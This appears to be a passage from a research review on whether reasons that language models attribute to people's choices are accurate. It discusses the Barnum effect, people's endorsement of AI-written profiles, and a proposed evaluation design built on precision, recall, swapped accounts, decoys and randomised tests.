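Here p₁ is the first reason's share of all the reasons counted. If four reasons are equally common, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity averaged 24.7 for reasons drawn from people's explanations and 40.3 for reasons drawn from their choices alone. Using people's own words therefore ruled out many reasons that only happened to fit their choices.

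The reasons depended much more on the gamble than on the person. The researchers could predict 76.3% of the held-out choices from the reasons people gave for a particular gamble, but only 65.1% from the reasons a particular person usually gave, which was no better than using everyone's reasons together. A persona that describes someone as cautious may therefore do little to explain why they chose one gamble over another.

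### Which mistakes can a quotation catch?

Suppose a restaurant asks customers why they ordered the pizza. Ana writes "I don't eat meat", Ben writes "It was quick", and Cara writes that it is the only thing her son will eat. A model that summarises these answers could make several different mistakes:

| Mistake | Example | Would a quotation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong theme | Ben wanted something cheap | Yes, if someone reads it |
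| Reason moved to another person | Ana wanted something quick | Only if the quotation names its author |
| Minority reason lost | The summary leaves out Cara's son | No, because there is nothing to quote |
| Motive added between the lines | Ana cares about animals | Only if the reader notices that she didn't say so |

Totals can hide some of these mistakes. If a model swaps Ana's and Ben's reasons, the number of people who gave each reason stays the same, so the ranking of themes will still be right. Comparing themes response by response, as both government evaluations did, would catch the swap.

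A summary can also seem complete because it keeps what is useful for another purpose, such as prediction. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, their simulations' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Such a summary could record that Ana avoids meat, which helps predict her next order, but leave out her reason.

The added motive is the hardest to catch because the quotation is real. Ana did write that she doesn't eat meat, and many people who avoid meat do so for the animals' sake. The other participant did describe themselves as very liberal. A useful check has to test whether the quoted words state the motive, not just whether they are consistent with it. Park and colleagues labeled stated answers separately from implied ones, which makes the difference easier to see, but they didn't test whether having to cite a passage made the labels more accurate.

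Some evidence supports other safeguards. The Department for Transport found that having several models vote on each theme improved the results. A vote should remove errors that only one model makes, but it won't remove a mistake that all the models make, such as assuming that vegetarians care about animals. Human review also helped, since about one in ten themes on the final lists in the live consultations had been missing from the tool's version.

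Letting a model report that it found no reason also seems useful. Fuławka and colleagues found that the model made up less when it first had to check whether a reason could apply to the gamble, though they don't give figures. With a rating threshold of 80, it identified no reason in 3.4% of trials. Accepting only reasons it rated 100 would have raised this to 25.1%, so a stricter standard would probably also discard reasons people had really given.

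A cautious model would write only that Ana doesn't eat meat. A restaurant that wanted to know whether she would order a pizza with vegan cheese would have to ask her why she doesn't eat meat.

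## If the person agrees, is the account right?

The restaurant could also write an account of why Ana ordered the pizza, show it to her and ask whether it is right. If the account says she cares about animals and she doesn't, she can correct it. But her agreement that the account describes her, or *endorsement*, doesn't guarantee that it is right. People also agree with accounts that would describe almost anyone, and a good argument can make a reason seem more likely than it is.

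### A personality sketch that fits almost everyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment Forer ran on his psychology class in 1948. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, and Forer made sure nobody could see anyone else's. All the sketches were identical. Most of the 13 statements, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", came from an astrology book.

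On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch about 4.3 on average, and only five rated it below 4. They marked an average of 10.2 statements as true. All but one accepted that they were self-critical, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

The students were less careful when they judged the questionnaire that had supposedly produced the sketch. One student accepted only five statements and still rated the questionnaire 4 out of 5. Across the class, these ratings were not significantly related to the number of statements a student had accepted. Forer concluded that people's judgements of a whole profile are more misleading than their judgements of each statement, so it is better to ask Ana about one reason at a time.

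Psychologists call people's readiness to accept such descriptions the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, point out that it needn't mean people are gullible, because many of the statements are true of them. People can often reject false statements that are specific. In one experiment they review, students rated a generic profile as more accurate than one based on their own test results, but also as less individual. The mistake is to assume that a description was written about you because it is true of you.

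Most of the studies that Dickson and Kelly review also found that people agree more readily with a description when it is flattering, or when someone tells them it is specifically about them. Machine-written accounts of preferences are often both flattering and presented as specific to the person. For example, "You value clear, well-organised answers" is a compliment that would suit most people who use a chatbot.

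A person's agreement is weaker evidence that an account is right if people readily agree with wrong accounts. Suppose a model's accounts are right 30% of the time, and 95% of people agree with a right one. If 20% of people would also agree with a wrong one, then by Bayes' rule, an account that someone agrees with has a 67% chance of being right. If 80% would, the chance is only 34%, barely higher than the 30% before anyone was asked.

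Recent studies have found similar effects with AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people judged fictitious predictions about their own behaviour that supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test. They found the AI predictions highly believable, and those who believed them more also tended to believe the astrological ones more. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive predictions seemed more valid, personal, reliable and useful. Because the predictions were fictitious, these results show how far people trust AI but provide little evidence of how well a model can describe someone.

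People also see personalisation where there is little of it. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), people used an AI tool to write a marketing campaign. About 90% of those with a fully or partly personalised tool felt it was tailored to their preferences, but so did 72.4% of those with a generic one. A company that surveyed only the first group might take the 90% as proof that its personalisation worked.

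Making people choose between two descriptions can help. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 23 pupils each saw a profile meant to describe them and its opposite, and 14 picked the right one. That is not significantly better than chance, but with so few pupils, significance required at least 17 correct picks, so a fairly accurate profile could still fail this test.

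### Can a model argue people into a reason?

People agree with generic accounts because such accounts are true of most people. A model can also make a specific but doubtful reason more believable by arguing for it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how much such arguments affect people's judgements of everyday situations. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one possible answer was the bedroom.

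GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of 200 answers, half of which were correct. For the answer "bedroom", it argued in favor that bedrooms are private and quiet, and against that many people share one. Neither argument contains new information about the person with the radio. People read one or both arguments about each answer, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average difference between these 3,000 ratings and earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

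| Argument shown | Social questions, correct answers | Social questions, wrong answers | General questions, correct answers | General questions, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers question whether it is obvious.

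The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change might reflect differences between the raters. Comparing the first two rows avoids this problem. Answers scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher on a five-point scale when people read the argument for the answer than when they read the argument against it, which is a large effect.

None of the questions was about the raters themselves. Ana knows whether she cares about animals, so a paragraph about vegetarians' usual motives probably wouldn't change her mind. The experiment is more relevant when people have little to check the account against. Someone who preferred one of two similar answers without thinking may have to judge which reason sounds likely, as they would for a stranger. The choice blindness experiments also suggest that people can accept false information about their own opinions, though participants in those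 experiments saw what looked like their own answers rather than an argument.

Researchers could test whether an argument for a proposed reason makes people more likely to agree with it by showing some people only the reason and others the reason with the argument. Until someone does, it seems safer to ask people about a reason before showing them an argument for it.

### Letting people correct the reasons

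People who are asked to edit an account can correct it as well as agree with it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this approach with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. They also checked whether the corrections helped to predict people's choices, so endorsement can be compared with accuracy.

The method has four steps:

1. **List possible reasons.** A language model looked at 100 pairs of options and gave five reasons why someone might choose each one. It condensed the reasons into general qualities, and the researchers used ten for each subject, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films.
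2. **Score the options.** The model judged which of two options had more of each quality. From many such judgements, the researchers worked out how each quality shows up in the options' embeddings.
3. **Propose reasons.** Participants made 20 choices. After each one, two of the three groups saw statements about three qualities on which the options differed strongly, such as "You aren't into action intensity".
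4. **Correct them.** One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could regrade it on five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The third group only made choices.

The statements present the difference between the two options as a fact about the person. Someone who picked a quiet drama over a war film because they liked the drama's lead actor would still be told that they aren't into action. Each statement is therefore a guess from a single choice, like the vegetarian explanation for choosing pizza, except that the person can object to it.

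The researchers averaged these responses to get a score for each quality. Suppose "You like emotional depth" appears after four choices, and "like" counts as 1. If the person keeps the statement three times and removes it once, the score is 0.75, because a removed statement counts as 0. If they regrade it to "aren't into" instead of removing it, that response counts as −1 and the score is 0.5.

A version of the Bradley–Terry model then combined the choices with the corrections, by finding the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

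total = misfit to choices + (λ/2) × |w|² + (μ/2) × |w − f|²

Here w represents how much the person cares about each quality, and f contains the rescaled averages from their corrections. The λ term penalizes extreme weights, and μ sets how strongly the corrections affect the result. If μ is 0, they have no effect.

To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each choice from the person's other choices, with and without the corrections. Participants also compared two profiles of themselves, one made with the corrections and one without, but had no measure of which predicted better. Each profile sorted the ten qualities by how much the person supposedly cared about them.

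| Subject and type of correction | Change in accuracy, tuned settings | Change in accuracy, original settings | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, regrade | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
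| Films, regrade | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.37 |

The last column comes from a six-point scale on which a positive number favours the corrected profile. All four preferences were statistically significant.

With tuned settings, keeping or removing reasons clearly improved predictions of people's judgements of the dilemmas, by 4.5 points, or about one more correct prediction in every 22. For films, the same kind of correction didn't improve predictions, yet people clearly preferred the profile that used it and gave higher ratings to its predictions of what they would choose. If Wojtowicz and colleagues had only asked people which profile they liked, the correction would have looked more successful for films than for dilemmas.

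Regrading improved accuracy for both films and dilemmas, so correction can make accounts more accurate as well as please people. It may have worked better for films because people could mark a supposed dislike as something they loved, instead of just deleting the statement. But that can't be the whole explanation, because keeping or removing statements worked better than regrading them for the dilemmas.

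The gap between preference and accuracy is wider in the third column. The researchers chose the settings for the tuned results afterwards and tested them on participants they hadn't used to choose them. This is a fair test of how well the method can work, but the profiles that people judged came from the original settings, which gave the corrections more influence. With those settings, only one of the four types of correction improved accuracy significantly, though people preferred the corrected profile for all four.

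People may have preferred these profiles because they recognised their own corrections in them. Someone who had repeatedly kept "You love emotional depth" would expect to see emotional depth near the top. People could also be right about their general taste in films even if that taste didn't predict which of two films they wanted to watch that day. The results show that people's preference for a profile was a poor guide to how well it predicted their choices, but they don't show that the preferred profiles were wrong.

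Accurate prediction is also limited evidence that an account is right. In the group that only made choices, the ten qualities predicted people's choices better than ten random directions in the embeddings, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, so the model had proposed qualities relevant to how people choose. For films, however, a standard statistical method that finds the main differences between options without naming them predicted choices about equally well. If someone chooses films for a favourite actor, who mostly makes emotional ones, "emotional depth" will predict many of their choices, and they may agree with it.

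### Values and musical taste

Other projects have asked people to judge accounts that a model wrote about them alone. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a GPT-4 chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans to find out which values an AI system should follow when it gives difficult advice. Each person picked one of three questions that someone might ask an AI system, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed how the AI should respond.

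The chatbot tried to get past slogans by asking people about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the person could edit until they were satisfied. Of the participants, 97% got as far as a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process.

Klingefjord and colleagues compared their process with Pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's. Their process got better ratings on all the relevant questions. This shows that people liked the interviews more than the voting, but not that the cards were specific to them. Testing that would have required participants to judge their own card against one written for someone else, or against a generic one.

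Klingefjord and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked people to choose wise values for the question they had picked. People chose cards written for that question 38.2% of the time, and cards written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the values apply to new situations. That may well be true, but the result would be the same if the cards were so agreeable that they seemed wise almost anywhere. The researchers also asked people which values were wise, rather than which were their own.

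Participants who began with an ideological statement felt just as well represented as the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview reveals what people care about beyond slogans. It could also mean that people tend to accept a sympathetic summary, whatever they said at first. Tracking participants' later choices would help to distinguish these explanations, because if people use the values on their cards, those with different cards should choose differently.

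Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, recruited 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer and had three models write profiles of each person's taste. Each profile was based on 15 tracks the person had often played over the past 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. Participants rated their own 12 profiles, mixed with five that belonged to random colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 7.

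People rated their own profiles higher than a random colleague's, so the descriptions contained at least some information about them. But this is an easy comparison, because a fan of metal can reject a profile about jazz even if their own profile isn't very precise. A harder test would use profiles of people with similar tastes. Comparing the profiles with descriptions that participants had written themselves would show how much the models had missed.

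The wording also affected the ratings, which differed significantly between the models but not between the four periods. Llama's profiles got the highest ratings, and they often named particular artists and tracks although the instructions discouraged it. Seeing a familiar name may help someone recognise a profile as theirs, but the name doesn't explain what they like about the music.

Sguerra and colleagues also used the profiles to recommend tracks, and found that the profiles people rated higher gave recommendations that were only slightly better, if at all. Neither the ratings nor the recommendation results show why someone played a track. One participant's record included eight plays of "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)", which they may have put on for their dog rather than because they liked it.

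### Authority over reasons and knowledge of causes

There is still a good case for asking people, even when their agreement is weak evidence about what moved them. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system should be able to recognise and endorse the values that guide it. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely means to something else. In their example, someone looking for a restaurant where they can reconnect with a close friend needs it to be open, but what they care about is whether it allows an intimate conversation.

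On this view, the person has some authority over which reasons count. Someone may have chosen their last three restaurants mainly for being nearby, and still want a recommendation service to look for quiet ones. The service should give that preference weight. A model that learned only from their past choices would keep recommending whatever was closest.

People can also settle what they value by thinking about it. Participants in the interviews reported coming away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. If the conversation helped someone form a value, their card could accurately describe how they want to choose from now on, even if it poorly describes how they used to choose. Checking the card against their past choices would then miss part of its purpose.

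Correction also gives people a say in how a system treats them. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the usual methods of learning preferences don't let people inspect or contest what a system has inferred. Someone whose profile says they avoid definitive judgements may dislike the description and the vague answers that come with it. They have a reasonable claim to change both, even if the description would have predicted their choices.

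Letting users correct an account only works if the correction affects what the system does. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that a music service could write one profile for users to read and another for making recommendations. That might please users and improve the recommendations, but correcting the first profile would not change the second unless the service linked them.

A person's authority is also weaker when the system has steered their answer. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another, then asked participants whether those people had become wiser. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the answers. This concern seems serious given how much GPT-4o's arguments affected people's judgements of everyday situations.

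People can decide which reasons they stand by without knowing what caused their choices. Suppose a model tells an annotator that they chose an answer because it was at the top of the screen. The annotator can reasonably reply that position is a bad reason to prefer an answer and that nobody should train an assistant on it. But if they add that position had no effect on them, they are making a causal claim, and they could be as wrong as the shoppers were about the stockings.

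It would therefore help to ask both "Is this why you chose it?" and "Is this a reason you want us to act on?" Someone who clicked on an insulting reply because it was funny might answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If Ana ordered the pizza because it was cheap but has since decided to avoid meat for the animals' sake, she might answer no and then yes when asked about animal welfare. The restaurant should consider her concern for animals when it plans her next meal, but it would be wrong to conclude that this concern was why she ordered the last one.

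## How can attributed reasons be tested against real people?

Ana's agreement with an account is weak evidence that it is right, since people can prefer accounts that predict their choices no better. Wang sets four requirements for the stronger claim that a model has explained a decision:

1. **Name the target.** Researchers should say what the account has to get right.
2. **Rule out weaker rationalisers.** A system that only predicts choices, or only writes good stories about them, should fail the test.
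3. **Use validation suited to the target.** Evidence about what someone looked at, for example, may not show what they valued.
4. **Limit the claim.** Success with one task and one group of people doesn't show that a model can explain decisions in general.

### What does the account have to get right?

Wang lists six types of target. The table applies them to the pizza chooser.

| Target | Possible claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
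|---|---|---|
| Preference | They care more about avoiding meat than about price | Choices where the meatless option costs more |
| Rule | They rule out meat, then take the cheapest dish | Choices where this rule and a weighing-up of features predict different dishes |
| Use of information | They read only the first line of each answer | Eye tracking, or hiding the rest |
| Process | They stopped at the first acceptable option | The order and timing of their search |
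| Context | They chose it because it was at the top | Swapping the order |
| Population structure | Some choosers avoid meat and others want something quick | Whether people's choices fall into distinct groups |

An account can name several causes, but Wang wants it to specify whether they compete, work together or apply to different people. Otherwise a model could list many motives and get credit for whichever one fitted.

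Wang also describes five systems that could pass a careless test:

- a program that predicts choices and gives no reasons
- a predictor with a storyteller attached, which explains whatever choice the predictor makes
- a model that sees the choice before writing a reason, as in Balepur and colleagues' persona inference
- a model that repeats familiar theories or published experiments
- a model that developers have tuned to write reasons that judges find convincing.

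Wang's main example is a model that predicts people's gambles and mentions loss aversion in its explanations. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win them €110 or cost them €100. They may dislike losses in particular, or risk in general. Researchers could offer them a choice between a certain €100 and a coin toss for €210 or nothing. This toss again offers €110 more or €100 less than the safe option, but nobody can lose money. If the person accepts it, they probably dislike losses, and if they refuse again, they probably dislike risk, unless they see missing out on the €100 as a loss. A model that had merely picked up the phrase "loss aversion" could use it in either case.

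Wang doesn't prescribe one experiment or score, because the right evidence depends on the target.

### A test in five steps

The design below is a proposal that combines techniques researchers have mostly used separately, often for other purposes. Suppose a food delivery company wants to know whether a model can explain its customers' orders.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
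| 1. Collect choices and stated reasons before anyone sees the model's accounts | What people say moved them, without the model's influence | Whether they are right |
| 2. Have coders match attributed reasons to stated ones without knowing who wrote them | How often the model and the person agree | Whether the model knew anything about that person |
| 3. Repeat the matching with other people's accounts and with decoys | How many matches come from common assumptions | Whether the remaining matches are operative reasons |
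| 4. Use the accounts to predict held-out choices | Whether they contain information about how the person chooses | Whether their reasons caused the choices |
| 5. Vary one attribute at random | Whether it affects choices, and for whom | Why it matters to them |

### Collecting the reasons first

Psychologists have long used this order to study how well people infer one another's thoughts. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, describe a method that William Ickes and others developed. Researchers film someone in conversation, then ask that person to watch the film and report what they were thinking at certain moments. Other people watch the film and guess those thoughts, and independent coders compare the guesses with the reports. Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, stresses that the guesser must not see the report, and that the report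 itself may contain errors.

The company's customers would likewise write down their reasons just after ordering. The model would then write its accounts from some of their orders and its other usual inputs, such as the customers' ages, without seeing their reasons.

If customers saw the model's account first, they might adopt its reasons. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) used a safer order. Annotators first picked the four citations they thought a research paper depended on most. The researchers then showed them a model's suggestions and asked whether they would change their answers. The company could do the same, since seeing the model's account might remind customers of reasons they had forgotten, but it should keep their first answers as the main standard.

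Some customers should order without being asked for reasons. Comparing their orders with the others' would show whether being asked changed what people ordered, as it changed the students' ratings of jam.

### Counting the matches

The coders need rules about what counts as a match. The two reasons should agree in direction as well as topic, so that doubting a sunscreen's plant ingredients doesn't match liking them. The attributed reason also has to be specific enough to be wrong. Riehm contrasts "You are someone who needs honesty", which nearly anyone would accept, with a statement that a particular remark about someone's brother hurt them. By this rule, "Wanted a nice dinner" is too vague to count as a match for anyone.

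Two measures then describe the fidelity of the accounts to people's stated reasons:

precision = matching reasons / all attributed reasons

recall = matching reasons / all stated reasons

In an invented example, 200 customers state 300 reasons. A model attributes 600 reasons to them, and 150 of these match a stated reason, with each stated reason counted only once. The model's precision is 150/600, or 25%, so three quarters of the reasons it attributes are ones customers didn't mention. Its recall is 150/300, or 50%, so its accounts include half of the reasons customers stated.

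Precision and recall can each mislead on their own. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) tests predictions of which of 11 product categories people would shop for. A simple method that always named all 11 had perfect recall but only 27% precision. A model that lists every reason for ordering pizza would also do well on recall.

### Would someone else's account do as well?

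Some of the 150 matches would occur even if the model knew nothing about the individual customers. To estimate how many, the company can swap accounts between customers who ordered the same dish. Suppose the swapped accounts match 110 reasons:

| Account | Attributed reasons | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own | 600 | 150 | 25% | 50% |
| Another customer's | 600 | 110 | 18% | 37% |

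gain = recall with own account − recall with swapped account

Knowledge of the individual adds 40 matches, or about 13 percentage points. The other 110 could come from knowing why people usually order these dishes. The result of one swap might be due to chance, so it is better to average over many.

Psychologists who study personality judgements make a similar distinction. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* separates normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people are usually like, from distinctive accuracy about one person. *Who Did I Swipe On?* separates the two by subtracting the average person's profile from each individual's.

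Group stereotypes can also produce matches. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, had 326 White American students watch interviews with men from the Middle East and guess their thoughts. Guesses closer to the stereotypes matched the men's reports better, although the researchers had expected students who relied on stereotypes to do worse. The stereotypes, which the researchers had collected from other students, were fairly mild. Guesses closer to what the men were saying aloud also matched better. A stereotype can therefore improve the score for a group, so a better score doesn't show that the guesser understood any particular person.

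The result of a swap depends heavily on whose account replaces the original. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a model sort news articles into categories using a user's past articles. The model was 10.1 percentage points more accurate with the user's own history than with a random person's. The gap fell to 3.6 points with a similar person's history and to 0.9 with a history assembled from other people's articles on the same topics, so most of the original gap came from the change of topic.

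The company can swap accounts between customers who ordered the same dish to see what the model adds beyond the order. If those customers also belong to the same demographic group, the swap shows what the model adds beyond both the order and the group. But the company shouldn't match customers on their stated reasons, because the accounts are supposed to identify those. Similarly, when Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace one user's record with another's in *Less Is Personal*, they match features such as topic and length, but not what the user did.

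Romanova and colleagues also found that a random user's history was worse than none. The main model, when given one, was 7.9 points less accurate than a model trained without histories. Swapped accounts could mislead in the same way, making the customer's own account look better than it is. The company should therefore add a third comparison, an account the model writes from the order alone. If these generic accounts matched 130 reasons, the rest of the customer's record would add only 20 more.

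The test should also use customers who were not in the model's training data. In Romanova and colleagues' study, the advantage of a user's own history over a similar person's was 3.2 points for users in the training data but only 0.65 for other users, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance.

In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator preferred answers written without a user's profile 62.5% of the time when it couldn't see the profile and 54.8% of the time when it could. With a scrambled profile, this shift was 57% smaller, so the evaluator was responding partly to the right profile, but 43% of the shift remained when the profile was wrong.

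### Adding decoys

A decoy is a believable reason that the model writes without any information about the customer. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a model why someone might choose either of two options, and their prompt could be used to produce decoys.

Coders would receive decoys mixed in with the real accounts. If they matched nearly as many decoys as attributed reasons, either their standard for a match would be too loose or the reasons would be too common. At the end of the study, customers could also mark which attributed reasons and decoys applied to them. If they accepted 80% of the attributed reasons and 70% of the decoys, the 80% would mostly reflect how readily they agree.

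The decoys need to be as plausible as the attributed reasons, or people may reject them just for sounding odd. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied which qualities predicted people's preferences between answers to maths and logic questions. People and three models each scored the answers for these qualities. Plausibility was among the top five predictors for all four scorers on Chatbot Arena, but for only one on the smaller MT-Bench dataset.

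### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

An account that identifies how someone chooses should help predict their other choices. The company could withhold some orders, give each account to a separate model, and ask the model to predict them. It could then repeat this with the swapped and generic accounts. The most useful orders would be those where the attributed reason and its main rival would lead to different dishes.

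*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a partial precedent. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to memories about them and one without. The researchers used a model to propose features that might explain some participants' choices, such as whether an answer made unjustified personal assumptions. They then used these features to predict other participants' clear preferences and were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always picking the answer written without memories.

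The two strongest predictors were more headings and greater length. As with the verbose answers in AlpacaEval, it isn't clear whether length itself influenced people. The result also concerns preferences that participants shared, so to test an account of one customer, the company would need to predict that customer's own orders.

### Changing one attribute at random

Random variation gives the best evidence about operative reasons. The company could offer the same pasta with or without bacon, choosing the version at random and keeping everything else the same. It would then compare how often people ordered it:

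effect = share who choose it without bacon − share who choose it with bacon

The results might look like this invented example:

| Customers | With bacon | Without bacon | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote that they avoid meat | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| The model didn't | 45% | 50% | +5 points |

Removing the bacon has a much larger effect on the customers the model described as avoiding meat, so its accounts correctly identify who cares more about meat. If the effect were 20 points in both groups, meat would matter to customers in general, but the accounts wouldn't distinguish those who care more from those who care less. If it were zero in both, the attributed reason would have no effect on this choice, however many customers had stated it.

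This experiment usually works better for groups than for individuals. Even after 50 choices with bacon and 50 without, the margin of error for one customer could be about 20 percentage points. The experiment also can't show whether people object to eating animals or dislike the taste, though offering a convincing vegan bacon would help. And it measures what influences new choices, which may differ from what influenced the original one.

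Changing one attribute without changing others is harder when the options are pieces of text. For example, an answer written to be warmer may also become longer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* varied only the chatbot's access to memories, but this also changed the length and layout of its answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) comes close to changing only one attribute, because people judged the same chatbot answers containing advertisements with and without a label.

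### Why an unmatched reason may not be invented

In the example, 450 of the model's 600 reasons match nothing that customers said. Some of these may still be accurate, because people leave things out. A customer may not mention price because it seems obvious, or because they don't want to admit that it mattered. They may also not have noticed an influence that shows clearly in their choices.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows when the features people don't mention can be informative. The researchers asked people which features mattered when choosing between imaginary mushrooms, and assumed that any feature left unmentioned was irrelevant. They then created extra training data by swapping those features between the mushrooms and keeping the same winner, which helped a model learn from fewer comparisons. But the 36 people in the user study were following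 scoring rules the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly what was supposed to matter, whereas someone ordering dinner has no such rules.

The company should therefore check the unmatched reasons against the later steps. Suppose the customers' choices support 90 of the 450, fail to support 210 after a fair test, and can't settle the other 150, such as wanting to cheer oneself up. The company could reasonably call the 210 invented, which is 35% of all the reasons the model attributed. It should report the 150 separately as unchecked.

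### Measuring exaggeration between groups

A model can also exaggerate how much groups differ. For example, it might write that 70% of students and 20% of office workers chose their meal because of the cost, when 45% of the students and 35% of the office workers gave cost as a reason.

| | Students | Office workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accounts | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Stated reasons | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

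exaggeration = gap in attributed reasons − gap in stated reasons

Here the model exaggerates the gap between students and office workers by 40 points, because it overestimates students' concern about cost by 25 points and underestimates office workers' by 15. The model's gap is also five times the real one, but that ratio is less useful when the real gap is close to zero, because a small error then makes the ratio very large.

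The gap measured in real people is an estimate. With 100 people in each group, its margin of error is about 14 points, so there might be no true difference, but a true gap of 50 points would be very unlikely.

Tests need to check individual matches as well as group totals, because a model could reproduce the 45% and 35% exactly while attributing cost concerns to the wrong students and office workers. Riehm distinguishes *tracking accuracy* from *directional bias*. A model with good tracking accuracy correctly identifies who cares more about cost, but it may still have a directional bias that makes it overstate everyone's concern.

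Students may also find it easier than office workers to admit that they are short of money. If so, the two groups would differ more in the reasons they give than in the reasons they act on. Varying prices at random would show whether students respond more to cost than office workers do.

### How consistent are the people?

Coders don't always agree on what counts as a match. In Hodges and Kezer's study, coders compared people's thoughts with others' guesses, and the reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across teams, out of a maximum of 1. Five judges who made the same kind of comparison in *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions* reached 0.85. A coder's own ratings can also change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated the same pairs of texts twice for similarity in meaning gave the same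 rating 19 times out of 24. Several coders should therefore judge each possible match.

The customers' preferences may also change. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared the same answers again three days later, and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight.

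The researchers describe their predictor's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% consistency for strong preferences. But consistency isn't the most that a predictor could achieve. Suppose each person has a stable preference and chooses in line with it with probability r. They will make the same choice twice if they follow it both times or depart from it both times:

consistency = r² + (1 − r)²

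If people's lapses are random and their preferences don't change, a consistency of 73.9% corresponds to an r of about 85%. A predictor that knew everyone's stable preference would then be right about 85% of the time, so the tested predictor had more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

The company should also ask customers for their reasons again a few days later. If customers repeated only 60% of their original reasons, the model's recall of 50% would look much better than if they repeated 95%.

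Averages over many people can be stable even when individuals are not. In *LLMAdBench*, preferences estimated from two random halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. A company may therefore be able to measure exaggerated differences between groups more reliably than the accuracy of a single customer's account.

### Can a model do the matching?

Coding thousands of reasons by hand is slow, so researchers may want a model to judge the matches. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why the raw results can mislead. They depend on the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real matches that it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of non-matches that it rejects:

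reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In the customers' own accounts, it would accept 135 of the 150 real matches and 90 of the 450 non-matches. The total of 225 would raise the model's measured precision from 25% to 37.5%. In the swapped accounts, the judge would report 197 matches, so the number attributed to knowing the individual would fall from 40 to 28.

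If people have also coded a sample, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the result, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the customers' own accounts, this gives (0.375 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 25%.

The correction can make the estimate less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between writers. Suppose human observers also attribute 600 reasons, and 160 match. If the judge is stricter with their less polished writing and has a specificity of 90%, it will report only 188 matches. Correcting this with the 80% specificity measured on the model's accounts would lower the total to about 97, although the observers had done better than the model. Fiedler found a similar reversal when comparing two models on real test questions, where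 a shared correction favored the wrong one with high confidence. The company would need a separate human-coded sample for each kind of account.

Judges can also have the same bias as the accounts they judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a GPT-5.2 judge picked the answer written with memories in 67.2% of comparisons, while participants picked it in 45.0%. A judge that overrates personal detail in answers might also overrate it in accounts of people's motives.

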